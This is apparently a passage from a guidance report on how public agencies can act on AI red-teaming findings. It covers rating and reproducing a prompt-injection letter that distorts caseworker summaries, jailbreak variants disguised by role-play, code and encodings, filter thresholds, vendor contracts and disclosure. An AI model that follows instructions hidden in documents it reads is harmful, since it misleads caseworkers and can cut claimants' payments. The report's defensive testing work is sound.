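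- **A newly published attack on the same model or product.** Someone adapts the attack to the agency's system and tries it, within two working days for the assistant and two weeks for the chatbot.
- **A report of a leak or a harmful reply.** The agency first limits the damage, then reproduces the failure and tests variations on it, since the person who reported it may have found only one example.
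- **An unusual shift in the live figures.** Participants in the NIST workshops wanted agreed "deviation thresholds" to start a review. One possible threshold is a doubling of refusals or flagged attacks compared with the previous four weeks.

For each trigger, the agency should name someone who can order the test without waiting for the product team to agree that the change is significant. It should also log each trigger it decides not to act on, and why, so that the risk owner can see whether the team is ignoring too many.

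A triggered test should postpone the next scheduled round only if it covers everything that round would have covered. If narrower tests could also postpone it, a service with frequent updates could go years without an expert attacking the whole system.

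## Turning a finding into a changed control

The worst failure in the caseworker example was a summary that wrongly said a claimant wanted to withdraw. An instruction hidden in a letter caused the error, and a caseworker who trusted the summary could have stopped the claimant's payments. The agency now has to find the fault, limit the damage, change a control, and check that the change works against similar letters as well as this one.

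### Reproducing and rating the failure

Developers start by rerunning the letter many times on the recorded version of the system. If an attack works 5% of the time, three tries have only a 14% chance of reproducing it, and developers need 59 tries for a 95% chance. Suppose this letter distorts the summary in 7 of 20 tries. The developers then cut the letter down, one paragraph at a time, until the attack stops working. This shows them which text matters and leaves them with a short test case.

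They also rate the finding. Severity depends on how badly the failure would hurt someone, how many people it could affect and whether the agency could undo the damage. Ease depends on the access, skill and number of tries an attacker needs. The withdrawal letter is severe, because a claimant could miss a rent payment before anyone noticed. It is also easy, because anyone can post a letter and this one works about a third of the time. An agency might respond to the ratings like this:

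| | Easy to exploit | Hard to exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harm | Contain it the same day and repair it before other work | Contain it unless the repair will take only a few days |
| Minor harm | Repair it in the next planned release | Record it and review the rating after each round |

Findings that look harmless separately can be dangerous together. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two flaws that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI at first thought that OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to attackers. It then combined them with an attack that hijacks the AI agent, and the combination worked about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the computers that the agent could reach in that session and impersonated the user on websites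 where the user had logged in. Developers should therefore reread the low-rated findings whenever a new finding arrives.

Automated testing can also produce more findings than people have time to check. *When AI leaves the lab*, an account of a UK government pilot that used AI agents in cyber defence, reports that careful scoping and filtering out low-confidence findings kept human review focused. Grouping findings by cause also helps, since the 24 core letters that distorted summaries might need anywhere from one repair to 24.

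### Tracing the cause

The testers saved each filter's verdict and each draft, so the developers can trace the letter through the system. In this example, the input filter let the letter through, the LLM followed the hidden instruction, and the output check approved the summary. The output check receives only the summary, and "the claimant wishes to withdraw" is an acceptable sentence on its own. Retraining the check would not help, because it has nothing to compare the sentence with. Giving it the letter too might help, but would also expose it to the hidden instruction.

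*GOV.UK Chat Guardrails* explains how staff can examine this kind of failure by copying a guardrail's exact prompt into Anthropic's testing workbench and running it again. They can also ask the model to explain its verdict. The explanation may suggest a cause, but a model can give a plausible reason that had no effect on its decision. A better test is to change the suspect phrase and see whether the verdict changes.

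Sometimes the control works but the text never reaches it. AISI found faults in the configuration of OpenAI's products that let malicious content in or out without triggering moderation. OpenAI had to change the configuration, because a better classifier would have made no difference.

### Limiting the damage

If a finding is severe and easy to exploit, the agency should contain it before the diagnosis is complete. It could turn off summaries and have staff read every letter, which is safe but slow. More narrowly, it could hold every withdrawal until a caseworker has read the original letter. This keeps the assistant running but protects claimants only from the one effect the testers saw.

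The agency also has to find out whether anyone has already used the attack. Staff can search past summaries for withdrawals and compare each summary with the letter it summarizes. If they find a withdrawal that the claimant never requested, the finding becomes an incident, and the agency restores that person's payments before working on the software.

Every temporary measure needs an owner and an end date. Without them, staff may still be working around the problem a year later, or someone may lift the restriction because they have forgotten why it was there.

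### Comparing the possible fixes

The agency can usually choose among several repairs. The speeds below are rough estimates for a small team and include some testing.

| Fix | Speed | What it covers | Likely side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the system prompt | Hours to a day | Many wordings, but the model may not comply | Different answers on unrelated subjects |
| Add a filter rule | Hours to a day | Text that matches the pattern | Blocks innocent text that also matches |
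| Move a classifier's threshold | Hours to a day | Everything the classifier scores | More refusals, or more missed attacks |
| Retrain a classifier | A day to several weeks | Related attacks, if the training examples are varied | May miss older attacks or refuse harmless requests |
| Restrict access rights | Hours to weeks | Every attack on the data removed | Some staff lose information they need |
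| Remove a feature | Minutes, if it has an off switch | Every attack that needs the feature | All users lose it |
| Change the model | Weeks | Hard to predict | New weaknesses, and most tests need repeating |

Restricting access or removing a feature is usually the best response to the most serious harms, because neither depends on how an LLM interprets a sentence. Changing the model is a poor fix for a single finding, because it would replace a weakness the agency understands with others it has not yet found.

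An agency can also combine a quick repair with a slower one. For the withdrawal letter, developers could respond the same day with a rule that flags any summary mentioning withdrawal and requires a caseworker to read the letter. If the rule flags 300 letters a month and each takes five minutes to read, reading them would take 25 hours a month. The developers can then work on a repair that covers other distortions, and remove the rule if the new control makes it unnecessary.

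### How GDS revised GOV.UK Chat's guardrails

GDS chose a new layer over a quick repair in July 2024. Red teaming had exposed problems that the team did not believe it could solve by rewriting the system prompt. *Output guardrails* records the three designs it considered for checking answers:

- A separate LLM call for each rule would be flexible and make failures easier to trace, but it would be slower and cost more.
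- A single call covering all the rules would be faster and cheaper, but harder to inspect, and the long prompt might cause mistakes.
- A model trained specially for the job could be more accurate, but it would need a large set of examples and repeated training.

GDS chose the single call, partly to meet the deadline for a live pilot. It had tested that design against separate calls but done only preliminary work on the specially trained model. According to the decision record, the team left the effect of rule order for later investigation and would need to watch the false positive rate in live use.

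That November, GDS reported that it had strengthened the guardrails again in response to earlier tests. It later wrote in a technical account that it had consulted content designers, legal advisers and red teams, including AISI's, on the input and output guardrails. The output check first ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and now runs on a Claude model, so the accuracy tests from 2024 are weak evidence about the current version.

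Red teaming also changed what the Government Digital Service (GDS) publishes. The UK government normally makes the source code of new services public, but jailbreak testing showed that seeing GOV.UK Chat's prompts would give an attacker a significant advantage. According to GDS's *Open sourcing GOV.UK Chat* (2025), the team decided to publish the program's logic and keep the prompts private. It expected this to make the private material harder to edit and test, which may also slow repairs.

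GDS says the guardrails significantly reduce risk, but its accounts give no attack success rate or false block rate from before and after a revision. The 508 attempts that Chat stopped in its pilots cannot show which change helped. GDS reports that Chat answers 88% of questions within its scope. The other 12% could include questions that a guardrail wrongly blocked and questions that the search could not match to any guidance, but GDS does not give a breakdown.

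### Choosing a threshold

Many classifiers give each message a score, and a threshold determines which messages are blocked. A stricter threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more ordinary questions.

In GOV.UK Chat's pilots, 508 of the 26,508 questions (1.92%) were jailbreak attempts. At that rate, 10,000 questions would include 192 jailbreak attempts and 9,808 legitimate questions. The performance figures for the two settings below are invented.

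| | Looser setting | Stricter setting |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks caught | 182 (95%) | 188 (98%) |
| Attacks missed | 10 | 4 |
| Legitimate questions blocked | 98 (1%) | 392 (4%) |
| Share of blocked messages that were attacks | 65% | 32% |

The stricter setting stops six more attacks and refuses 294 more legitimate questions, or 49 for each extra attack stopped. It is worth using if one successful attack would do more harm than 49 wrongful refusals. If each refusal leads to a phone call that costs the agency £5, the 49 refusals cost £245 and also take up the callers' time. Blocking a rude remark about a minister hardly justifies that, but blocking instructions that help someone harm themselves probably does, provided the filter does not also turn away people asking for help.

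Later layers reduce the benefit of a stricter input filter. In the earlier tax evasion example, just over one in five attacks that passed the input filter led to a bad answer. At that rate, stopping six more attacks prevents only one or two bad answers, with about 220 refusals for each bad answer prevented.

The trade-off also depends on what share of questions are attacks. If the share were 0.5% instead of 1.92%, the stricter setting would refuse about 199 legitimate questions for each extra attack it stopped. The pilot's 1.92% counts only the attempts that GDS detected, so an agency should use an estimate from its own service and check whether doubling or halving it would change the decision.

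Persistent attackers strengthen the case for the stricter setting. If each try is independent, someone who makes ten tries has a 40% chance of getting past the looser filter at least once and an 18% chance of getting past the stricter one. But suspending an account after four blocked messages would reduce the chance at the looser setting to about 19%, with far fewer refusals than the stricter setting. The agency would need a quick way to restore accounts, because a person who keeps asking about an abusive partner might trigger the filter four times.

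An agency can also use different thresholds for different requests, such as the stricter setting for messages that would make the assistant open a file and the looser one for questions about published guidance. A refusal does less harm if it includes a link to the right page or the phone number of someone who can help.

### Repairs by suppliers and central teams

When a fault is in a rented model or product, the agency can contain it but the supplier has to repair it. The speed of the repair depends on the kind of fault. OpenAI fixed the two flaws that CAISI reported in ChatGPT Agent within one business day. Its work with AISI on safeguards against biological misuse took months. The two teams met roughly once a week from May to August 2025. AISI attacked the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and AISI attacked again.

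AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports, and in response OpenAI changed the product's engineering, corrected how it enforced its policies, and retrained classifiers. By the end of the most intensive period, AISI needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak, and its attempts set off many warnings. On the live service, those warnings would probably have led to a ban.

This is evidence that repeated attack and repair can make a system harder to break, but the account comes from OpenAI and gives no success rates from before and after the repairs. AISI also had access that ordinary attackers lack, so its effort does not directly show how much a criminal would need. Anthropic similarly made targeted improvements to its filters after tests by AISI and CAISI, besides restructuring its safeguards, according to the law firm Burges Salmon.

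Singapore provides tests and guardrails centrally. Litmus tests an agency's application, and Sentinel supplies filters that the application can call while it runs. GovTech Singapore's *Litmus* says developers can build the tests into their release process, so that a change to the application triggers a new test. UNDP's *Responsible AI* says the test reports help teams find and resolve problems before launch.

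Sentinel filters prompt injection, off-topic messages and, through LionGuard, offensive language. GovTech Singapore also lists planned filters for personal data and leaks of the system prompt. Agencies can adjust the confidence thresholds. Thian reports in *Five ways that GovTech Singapore is derisking AI development* that a government platform offers approved commercial models with Sentinel already built in, so an agency doesn't have to integrate the filters itself.

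The two services make a feedback loop possible. If a Litmus test shows that a chatbot answers abusive messages in Singlish, the agency can tighten the relevant filter and run the test again. If several agencies report the same failure, GovTech can improve the filter once for all of them, including small agencies that could not easily retrain it themselves. But a bad update to a shared filter could affect every agency at once, so each agency should test the update on its own legitimate requests before accepting it.

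GovTech has published little about how well this works in practice. In its descriptions of the services, it does not say how many findings led to a repair, or how attack success and false block rates changed afterwards. The Litmus page and GovTech Singapore's *Sentinel* both carried the label "proof of concept" in May 2025. In its Sentinel documentation, GovTech promises a benchmarking report "soon". Its published test results for LionGuard 2 cover only that filter, not the combined effect of testing and repair.

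### Testing variations on the attack

A repair can stop the reported attack but miss others that are nearly the same. Suppose testers write 40 new letters that distort the caseworker assistant's summaries. Ten add a false request to withdraw the claim, and the other 30 add a false statement that the claimant has moved abroad, found work or come into money. The rule about withdrawals flags nine of the first ten and none of the other 30, although any of these errors could stop a payment. A better repair is to require a caseworker to read the original letter before changing any payment.

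Changing the form of a request can have the same effect. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested Llama Guard, a widely used filter, on 100 harmful requests in plain English, and it blocked 72%. When they disguised the same requests, it blocked 50% if a role-play template split up the words, 20% if program code surrounded the request, and 12% if an encoding replaced the text with strings of letters and numbers.

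In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) studied how well developers can repair a filter after seeing only a few attacks. For each of six jailbreak strategies, they gave an LLM one successful example and had it write 1,000 variations. They used these to build several defences, including text patterns and a retrained classifier. The patterns and the classifier each made attacks of the same kind at least 15 times less successful.

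The patterns were much less effective when the researchers altered the strategies, for example by using Morse code instead of a simpler cipher. The retrained classifier reduced the attacks' success rate more than 240-fold on the original strategies and more than 15-fold on the altered ones. If an attack had worked 30% of the time, it would then work about 0.1% of the time with an original strategy and 2% with an altered one.

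The results are encouraging for one example per strategy, but the models date from 2024 and the researchers chose the altered attacks themselves. A real attacker could keep adapting to the new filter. The study also assumes that someone detects a successful jailbreak, and an agency that never notices the attack has no example to learn from.

After a repair, testers should vary the attack's wording, its language, the harm it seeks and the place where the instruction appears. They should withhold some variations from the developers, who might otherwise repair only the ones they have seen. Testers still need to rerun the original letter, but that alone is weak evidence that the repair worked. If the repair reduced the letter's success rate from 35% to 5%, ten reruns would still have a 60% chance of showing no successful attack.

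A filter in daily use can be updated quickly too. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese technology company Sangfor has updated its commercial guardrail since April 2026. Staff spend about two hours confirming a new threat and collecting at least 30 examples. LLMs then write about 4,000 harmful and harmless examples, other checks remove poor-quality ones, and the software retrains the guardrail. One update takes 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 by hand. In two months, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats without handing them over to staff.

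The reported times are measured from when staff begin to confirm a threat, so they exclude the time before anyone noticed it. The system handles only single messages or single exchanges, so it would not learn from a jailbreak spread over six messages. It failed to close only one threat, an attack in a language with little training data, because the LLMs that wrote the examples were weak in that language. An agency might have the same problem with Welsh, and would then need people to write at least some of the examples.

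Methods that automatically find new attacks also have gaps. Yang and colleagues' system, AdaptiveGuard, looks for messages unlike those in its training data and learns from them. It needed a median of only two training updates to reach its best performance against a new attack. But when Ming and colleagues tested it on misinformation written in ordinary language, it did not flag the messages as unusual, so it did not adapt. They were comparing it with their own system, but their explanation is convincing. A request for wrong but normal-sounding benefits advice could go undetected for the same reason.

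### Checking for side effects

The Sangfor experiments also show how a repair can cause new refusals. The original guardrail caught only 43% of harmful requests about gambling and wrongly flagged 18% of harmless ones. Ming and colleagues first retrained it only on the new examples it got wrong or was unsure about. It then caught 90% but still wrongly flagged 9%. When they also included some of the examples it already handled well, it caught 99% and wrongly flagged 1.5%.

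The harmless examples were deliberately close to the harmful ones, such as requests for material that discourages gambling. If they had been unrelated, the guardrail could have learned to block the whole subject. A benefits agency that retrains a filter on requests for help committing fraud should also include harmless questions about how to report fraud or correct a mistake on one's own claim.

A finding can also be that a guardrail already blocks too much. Sangfor's original guardrail flagged 67% of harmless role-play requests because it treated the format itself as a warning sign. Retraining reduced this to 1.7%, and the guardrail still caught about 97% of harmful requests.

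Sangfor tests each new version against the older threats as well as the new one before releasing it. It uses the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 here and falls when a filter misses attacks or flags harmless requests. A new version must score at least 95 on the new threat and lose no more than five points on any earlier one. Agencies could use a similar rule, with two changes. The F1 score doesn't show which kind of error has increased, so they should set separate limits for missed attacks and false blocks. Because Sangfor compares each version only with the one before, a filter could lose four points in every update and still pass. Comparing it with a fixed older version as well would reveal the decline.

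No stored test can catch every side effect. In the role-play update, an extra stage of training improved the guardrail's score on all five threats it had already learned. But its score on a sixth threat, requests disguised with mathematical symbols, fell from 73 to 69. The guardrail had not yet trained on that threat, so a team without examples of it would have seen only improvements. The next update raised that score to 97.

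Changes elsewhere in the application can have similar effects. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), a paper by researchers at GovTech and the University of California, Berkeley, cites studies in which small changes to a system prompt, or even its length, made an application less safe. Adding a sentence that tells the model to be firmer about fraud could therefore weaken a refusal on another subject.

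Agencies that buy a ready-made guardrail should also check whose definition of harm it was trained on. Sangfor, for example, trained its system to block misinformation about territorial sovereignty. A European agency might not want its chatbot to apply the same definition.

### Keeping the case and closing the finding

Once the repair works, testers add the attack to the regression suite. In *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, Zhou (2026) describes a process in which testers explore freely, sort the successful attacks and turn a selection into fixed, reproducible tests. Zhou recommends rerunning the suite automatically after changes such as a new model.

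The expected result should describe what the system must or must not do, because the exact wording of a good reply will vary. For the withdrawal letter, the summary must not say that the claimant wants to withdraw, and it must include the letter's change of address. The case also needs a few variations, the number of tries, and the layer that should stop the attack. It needs a genuine withdrawal letter that the assistant should summarise correctly, because otherwise a system that never mentioned withdrawals would pass.

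The Government Digital Service has a similar tool, *govuk-chat-evaluation*, for testing the parts of GOV.UK Chat. It runs stored inputs through one component and compares the results with the expected outputs. An agency should restrict access to its regression suite because the suite is in effect a collection of attacks that once worked.

Someone other than the developer who made the repair should close the finding. They check that the attack and its variations now fail, that legitimate requests still work, and that the repaired version is in live use. The agency should lift the temporary restrictions only after these checks pass. Zhou also recommends deciding in advance which results will block a release or start an incident response, because otherwise a test may not lead to any change.

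Some failure rates will never reach zero. Suppose six of 300 new letters still distort the assistant's summaries after the repair. That is 2%, with a 95% interval from 0.9% to 4.3%, so the assistant meets its 5% pass mark. A caseworker now reads the letter before changing a payment, but a tired caseworker can miss errors. The agency could also notify claimants two weeks before any payment stops, so they could object even if both the software and the caseworker had failed.

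The risk owner can then accept the remaining risk, reduce it further or switch off the summaries. An owner who accepts the risk should record the reason, the date the acceptance expires and the events that would reopen the finding, such as a new model or a complaint from a claimant who never asked to withdraw.

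## Carrying findings into policy, contracts and public reporting

Some findings need a decision before anyone can fix them. Suppose testers plant records for two claimants, Tom Farrow and his former partner, Ruth Amory, whose claim belongs to another team. A caseworker asks the assistant for Tom's history, and the summary includes case notes about Ruth because the assistant searched by address and the two once lived together.

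Developers could change the search in an afternoon so that it covers only one claim number. However, some caseworkers have a good reason to look at a whole household, for example to check whether two people should be claiming as a couple. It is not the developers' job to decide how much a caseworker may learn about a claimant's former partner.

### Who decides

If testers get a benefits chatbot to estimate someone's payments, the head of benefits policy has to decide whether estimates are a useful answer or advice the agency should not give. If a filter keeps missing medical details, the official responsible for the case files may decide that the assistant should not hold those details at all. The head of operations decides whether temporary staff may use the assistant, and the risk owner decides whether it stays in use. The agency's data protection officer (DPO) advises on these decisions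 but should not make them, because the DPO's legal role is to check them independently.

A risk owner needs the authority to switch the system off and the money to repair it. For GOV.UK Chat, the Government Digital Service names its Director of Products and Services as the senior responsible owner. Someone that senior can act quickly, but anyone responsible for a product's success also has a reason to keep it running. One safeguard is to put the data protection officer's advice in writing and require the owner to explain any departure from it.

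New York's city government kept a chatbot online for almost two years after reporters showed it was telling businesses to break the law. The city launched the MyCity chatbot in autumn 2023 to answer business owners' questions about local rules. Reporters from The Markup and THE CITY, two nonprofit newsrooms, tested it in early 2024. It said employers could take a cut of workers' tips and landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers. The reporters had asked ordinary questions, so a business owner could have got the same answers without trying to trick the chatbot.

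Mayor Eric Adams acknowledged the problems but said the chatbot needed real-world experience to improve, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024). The city told users not to treat the replies as legal or professional advice. It also improved some answers and appeared to narrow the range of questions the chatbot would accept.

The warning was a weak remedy. *The Mitigating ‘Hidden’ AI Risks Toolkit*, from the UK Government Communications team that built an AI assistant for civil servants, argues that disclaimers are unlikely to work alone because few people read them. Even a shopkeeper who reads the warning may not recognise a wrong answer about tips, since people ask such questions when they don't know the law.

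In March 2025 the city extended the chatbot to government services in general. That December, the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) found that it was still in beta testing and still not consistently accurate. A summary from the New York City Comptroller (2025) recommends reviewing whether to continue, change or end the whole MyCity project, of which the chatbot was a small part. The technology office disagreed with this and the other six recommendations.

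The next mayor, Zohran Mamdani, shut down the chatbot. In January 2026 he called it "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that a member of his transition team had seen the newsrooms' coverage and suggested cutting the chatbot as a possible saving. The city had taken it down by 4 February, 22 months after The Markup reported that it was still active.

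Someone eventually acted on the findings, but only after press coverage, an election and a budget gap. We cannot tell whether the errors alone would have led to action. If a risk owner had agreed in advance which results would close the service, they would have had to close it in 2024 or explain in writing why not.

### One finding from discovery to the public register

The agency might set the following deadlines for the case notes about Ruth Amory, counted from the day the testers report the finding. The deadlines are illustrative, except for the 72-hour limit, which comes from UK data protection law.

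| Where the finding goes | What happens | Deadline | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk owner | Turns off the address search and decides whether the rest of the assistant stays on | Same day | Signed decision, with reasons and an expiry date |
| Data protection officer | Checks the logs for real cases and advises whether to notify the regulator | Log check within 2 days, and any notification within 72 hours of the agency learning of a breach | Breach log |
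| Repair plan | The product manager lists the cause, the repair, its owner and the test that will close it | 5 working days | Numbered entry in the tracker |
| Vendor contract | The contract manager reports the fault in the vendor's search software | Report on the same day, repair within 15 working days | Vendor's ticket and the agency's re-test results |
| Staff rules | The head of operations sets out who may read notes on other people in a household | 10 working days | Dated instruction to staff |
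| Privacy impact assessment | The team reassesses the address search | Before the search returns | Revised assessment and the DPO's advice |
| Public register | The agency describes the failure and what it changed | 30 days after the repair, or 90 days after the finding if that comes first | Dated entry |

The test exposed no real person's data, but the system may already have exposed real claimants' data in the same way. Suppose the logs contain 14 summaries that drew on a second person's file, and in nine of those cases the caseworker had no reason to see that file. The agency then has a personal data breach. It must notify the regulator unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk, and it must tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. A note giving the new address of someone who has left a violent partner would easily count as high risk.

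US federal agencies call the tracked repair plan a plan of action and milestones. Each entry needs one owner, one due date and one test that the repair must pass before the entry is closed. If only the risk owner can extend a due date, a repair cannot be delayed for months without a senior official knowing.

The risk owner still has to decide what to do about the address search. One option is to restore it only for the team that handles joint claims, so other caseworkers would have to ask that team for help. At 40 requests a week and ten minutes each, this would take nearly seven hours of staff time each week, which seems worthwhile to keep Ruth's notes away from most of the office.

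If the privacy impact assessment stated that the assistant retrieves only the claim a caseworker is working on, the team should correct that false statement and check the others that relied on it. If the risk remains high after the agency has done what it can to reduce it, UK law requires the agency to consult the regulator before going ahead.

Permissions should prevent caseworkers from seeing the wrong notes, because a caseworker who has read a note cannot forget it on instruction. Government Communications also warns that people oversee AI systems poorly when they lack the time, expertise or authority to challenge them. Its toolkit cites research on judges who reviewed an algorithm's bail recommendations, in which 90% of their overrides added bias. Staff rules should therefore cover something caseworkers can do, such as reporting any wrong notes that appear through a button on the screen.

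The final step is to report findings in the public register. In its entry for GOV.UK Chat, GDS gives the date of the privacy assessment and describes the risk of jailbreaking, but lists no individual findings. The benefits agency could add two sentences saying that testers found the assistant showing notes from other claims and that the agency restricted the search. Register entries also need updating when a service grows. GDS wrote its October 2025 entry for a four-week trial with at most 2,000 users.

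### Contract terms

The agency can turn off the address search, but only the vendor can repair the software behind it. How soon the vendor does so depends largely on four contract terms: notice of changes, the right to test, the time allowed for fixes and access to logs.

A useful notice clause requires the supplier to give the agency 30 days' warning of any planned change to the model, its filters or its settings, and to keep the old version available so that testers can run the same attacks on both versions. The clause should mention settings because a supplier can change how a model behaves without changing the model's name. Emergency security fixes need an exception that allows notice on the same day.

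The contract should give the agency's staff and contractors the right to test, list the permitted techniques, and stop the vendor from suspending accounts or suing over authorised tests. These terms also have to bind the companies behind the vendor. OMB points out that US agencies often get language models through resellers and integrators, so what they can learn or change depends on the developer's cooperation. A reseller's permission is little help if the developer's own terms forbid the test. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI gave the UK's AISI resources including internal policy guidance and access to its safety monitoring models. Few agencies will get that much, so a test account that displays each filter's result is a more realistic request.

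Repair deadlines should run from the date the agency reports a flaw, since a vendor could otherwise spend weeks disputing it. The contract might require the vendor to contain a severe flaw within one working day and repair it within 15. If the vendor misses a deadline, the agency should be able to stop paying for the affected feature and eventually end the contract. I would ask vendors to promise only that they will respond on time, since none can honestly promise that every jailbreak will fail.

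To find the nine real cases, the agency needed to know who asked each question, when they asked it, and which passages the assistant retrieved. The contract should list those fields and specify how long the vendor must keep them and how quickly it must hand them over. If the vendor takes two weeks to send the logs, warnings to people in danger from the breach will be delayed by that long.

OMB's rules on "unbiased AI" already use part of this structure. Under them, agencies should consider requiring new disclosures when a vendor adds features, and should make the main requirements material to payment, so that they can terminate the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. Agencies have to write their own terms for leaks and jailbreaks, but OMB's timing is worth copying. Where practicable, agencies should amend an existing contract before they exercise any option to extend it,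 which is also when a vendor has most reason to agree.

A small council will probably have to accept a large vendor's standard terms. But it can buy through a central government agreement with better terms, or design the service to depend less on the contract. If the council's own software passes each question to the model, the council can keep its own logs, request a fixed model version where the vendor offers one, and switch the service off without needing anyone's permission.

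### Reporting a flaw that someone else must fix

The fault in the address search probably affects every agency that uses the same product. Software companies handle such flaws through coordinated disclosure, in which whoever finds the flaw tells the maker privately, allows time for a repair (often 90 days), and then publishes the flaw.

AI flaws fit this routine less well. A jailbreak may work on models from several companies, and many failures have no faulty line of code to correct. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) makes three proposals. Finders would use a standard report form, so that developers could reproduce and sort flaws quickly. Developers would run disclosure programmes that cover harmful behaviour as well as security holes, and would promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith. A shared coordination centre would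 pass each report to all the companies and users the flaw might affect. The proposals draw on long experience with software flaws, but the paper does not show that they work for AI.

An agency can follow most of the plan now. It sends the vendor the recorded finding and how many tries succeeded. It sets a publication date in the first message, because a vendor has less reason to hurry if the flaw can stay private indefinitely. It also warns the national cybersecurity agency and other public bodies that use the product, leaving out the details an attacker would need.

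The number of tries matters because a vendor can dismiss a single bad reply as chance. According to CSET's *Revisiting AI Red Teaming*, participants in DEF CON's second public red-teaming event had to show that their inputs were statistically likely to produce bad outputs. The organisers also counted a result as a flaw only if it significantly violated the model card, the developer's published description of the model. That rule gives both sides a fixed standard, but it would probably exclude many failures that matter to a public body, such as a wrong answer about housing vouchers, so the agency needs its own definition of failure in the contract.

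### From findings to purchasing rules

Findings can also affect what an organisation buys next, which was one aim of a US Defense Department exercise on medical chatbots. The department's AI office and Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that runs public AI tests, recruited more than 200 participants, including clinicians and healthcare analysts. DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes biases* describes how the participants used fictional patients to test three well-known LLMs on summarising clinical notes and giving medical advice. They reported more than 800 potential vulnerabilities and biases, some related to patients' demographics.

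The department announced the results in January 2025. It promised benchmark datasets for evaluating future vendors and a playbook for similar exercises elsewhere in the department. CDO Magazine's *DoD Red-Teaming Pilot Identifies 800 AI Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025) adds that the department expected the work to shape its policies on generative AI.

The department does not appear to have published either the datasets or the playbook. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* still called the study "yet-unpublished" in November 2025. The department may have used the findings internally, but outsiders cannot check. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* argues that the department needs to set standard safety thresholds for procurement and store benchmarks in a shared repository.

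The figure of 800 is also of little use for judging the models. It averages about four potential problems per participant, and the department did not say how many were reproducible or duplicates, or how serious they were. The department sensibly masked the models' names during testing to prevent bias, but it later declined to name them when DefenseScoop asked, so a hospital could not use the results to choose between products.

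A buyer can turn each serious finding into a test that bidders must pass. If one model's summaries leave out a symptom more often for women than for men, the next tender can include 50 pairs of notes that differ only in the patient's sex and set a maximum acceptable difference in omission rates between women and men. The buyer should keep some pairs secret so that bidders cannot prepare for them.

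### Publishing the results

Humane Intelligence also helped run an exercise whose full report never came out. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, about 40 researchers spent two days in October 2024 attacking AI systems at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia, as part of NIST's ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI) programme. They found 139 new ways round the safeguards of systems including Meta's Llama model and Synthesia's avatar generator. Llama gave information about joining terrorist groups when the researchers asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati.

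Several unnamed sources told the magazine WIRED that officials withheld the report to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said that publishing such work had been "very difficult" under President Biden as well. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment.

There is better evidence that the exercise took place. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025), the organisers' account, describes four companies that submitted systems, two teams of attackers chosen from the 30 best performers in an online round, and an "undisclosed U.S. government partner". In *Red Teaming 2*, a participant also recalls 30 invitations and four targets. The organisers' paper does not give the number of findings, so it does not confirm the figure of 139.

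The missing report probably deprived agencies of findings they could have used. An agency serving Gujarati speakers with a chatbot built on Llama would have wanted to know about the language problem in 2024. The attackers also assessed whether NIST's Generative AI Profile was useful for red teaming and, according to The Decoder, found some of its categories too vague. Other agencies were using the profile to plan their tests.

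Withholding results can be justified when they contain working attacks, especially if the system is still vulnerable to them. Withholding may also persuade companies to join voluntary tests, since few would volunteer if they expected bad publicity. This second reason is much weaker when an agency tests a product it pays for, because the contract can require the vendor to cooperate.

Embarrassment is a bad reason to withhold results, but agencies have to plan for it, because a manager who expects hostile headlines may order an easier test. Publishing the testers' hours, skills and access with the results makes an easy test harder to hide.

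NIST took a middle course with a related part of ARIA. In November 2025 it published a report by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues on a pilot with seven applications from five organisations (NIST, 2025). The report labels its example applications only A, B and C, so readers cannot tell which product did badly. The pilot also used harmless stand-ins for private or dangerous information. In one task, testers tried to make an application reveal the plot of a television series. NIST could therefore print the testers' instructions in full without helping anyone to cause harm, and readers can reuse the method. In September 2026 NIST followed the report with a manual for planning similar evaluations.

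Another option is to publish a summary, as NIST did in a blog post, *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. Singapore used the results of its 2024 exercise on cultural bias as data for new tools such as benchmarks, according to Kennedy and colleagues, who include an IMDA official. Other developers can then test for the same bias, which may be more useful to them than a list of offensive replies.

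I would have most public bodies publish in two stages. Within a month of each round, the agency releases the number of attempts, the findings by severity and language, the number still open, and the false block rate. It describes each serious flaw once it is repaired or after 90 days, whichever comes first, and keeps the working prompts private. If a flaw is still open on day 90 and even a general description would help attackers, the agency should switch off the affected feature or explain the delay to its auditor in confidence. The agency should commit to these dates before the round begins, when nobody knows whether the results will be embarrassing or who will be in office when they are published.

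### Measuring whether findings lead to change

Time to fix is the obvious measure, but it can mislead if it leaves out findings that are still open. If an agency repairs seven of a round's ten findings in 4, 6, 9, 12, 15, 21 and 30 days, and the other three are still open after 100, 130 and 160 days, the median for the repaired findings is 12 days. The median for all ten is 18 days, but even that doesn't show how long the three open findings, which matter most, have gone unrepaired. The agency should report the median for all findings, the number still open and the age of the oldest. It should also report containment separately, because a flaw that takes 60 days to repair does much less harm if staff turned off the feature on the first day.

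A repeat finding is a failure with the same cause as one the agency has already closed. If 4 of the 18 findings in a new round are repeats, the repeat rate is 22%, and the agency should ask whether its repairs are too narrow. A low rate is reassuring only if the testers tried new variations on the old attacks.

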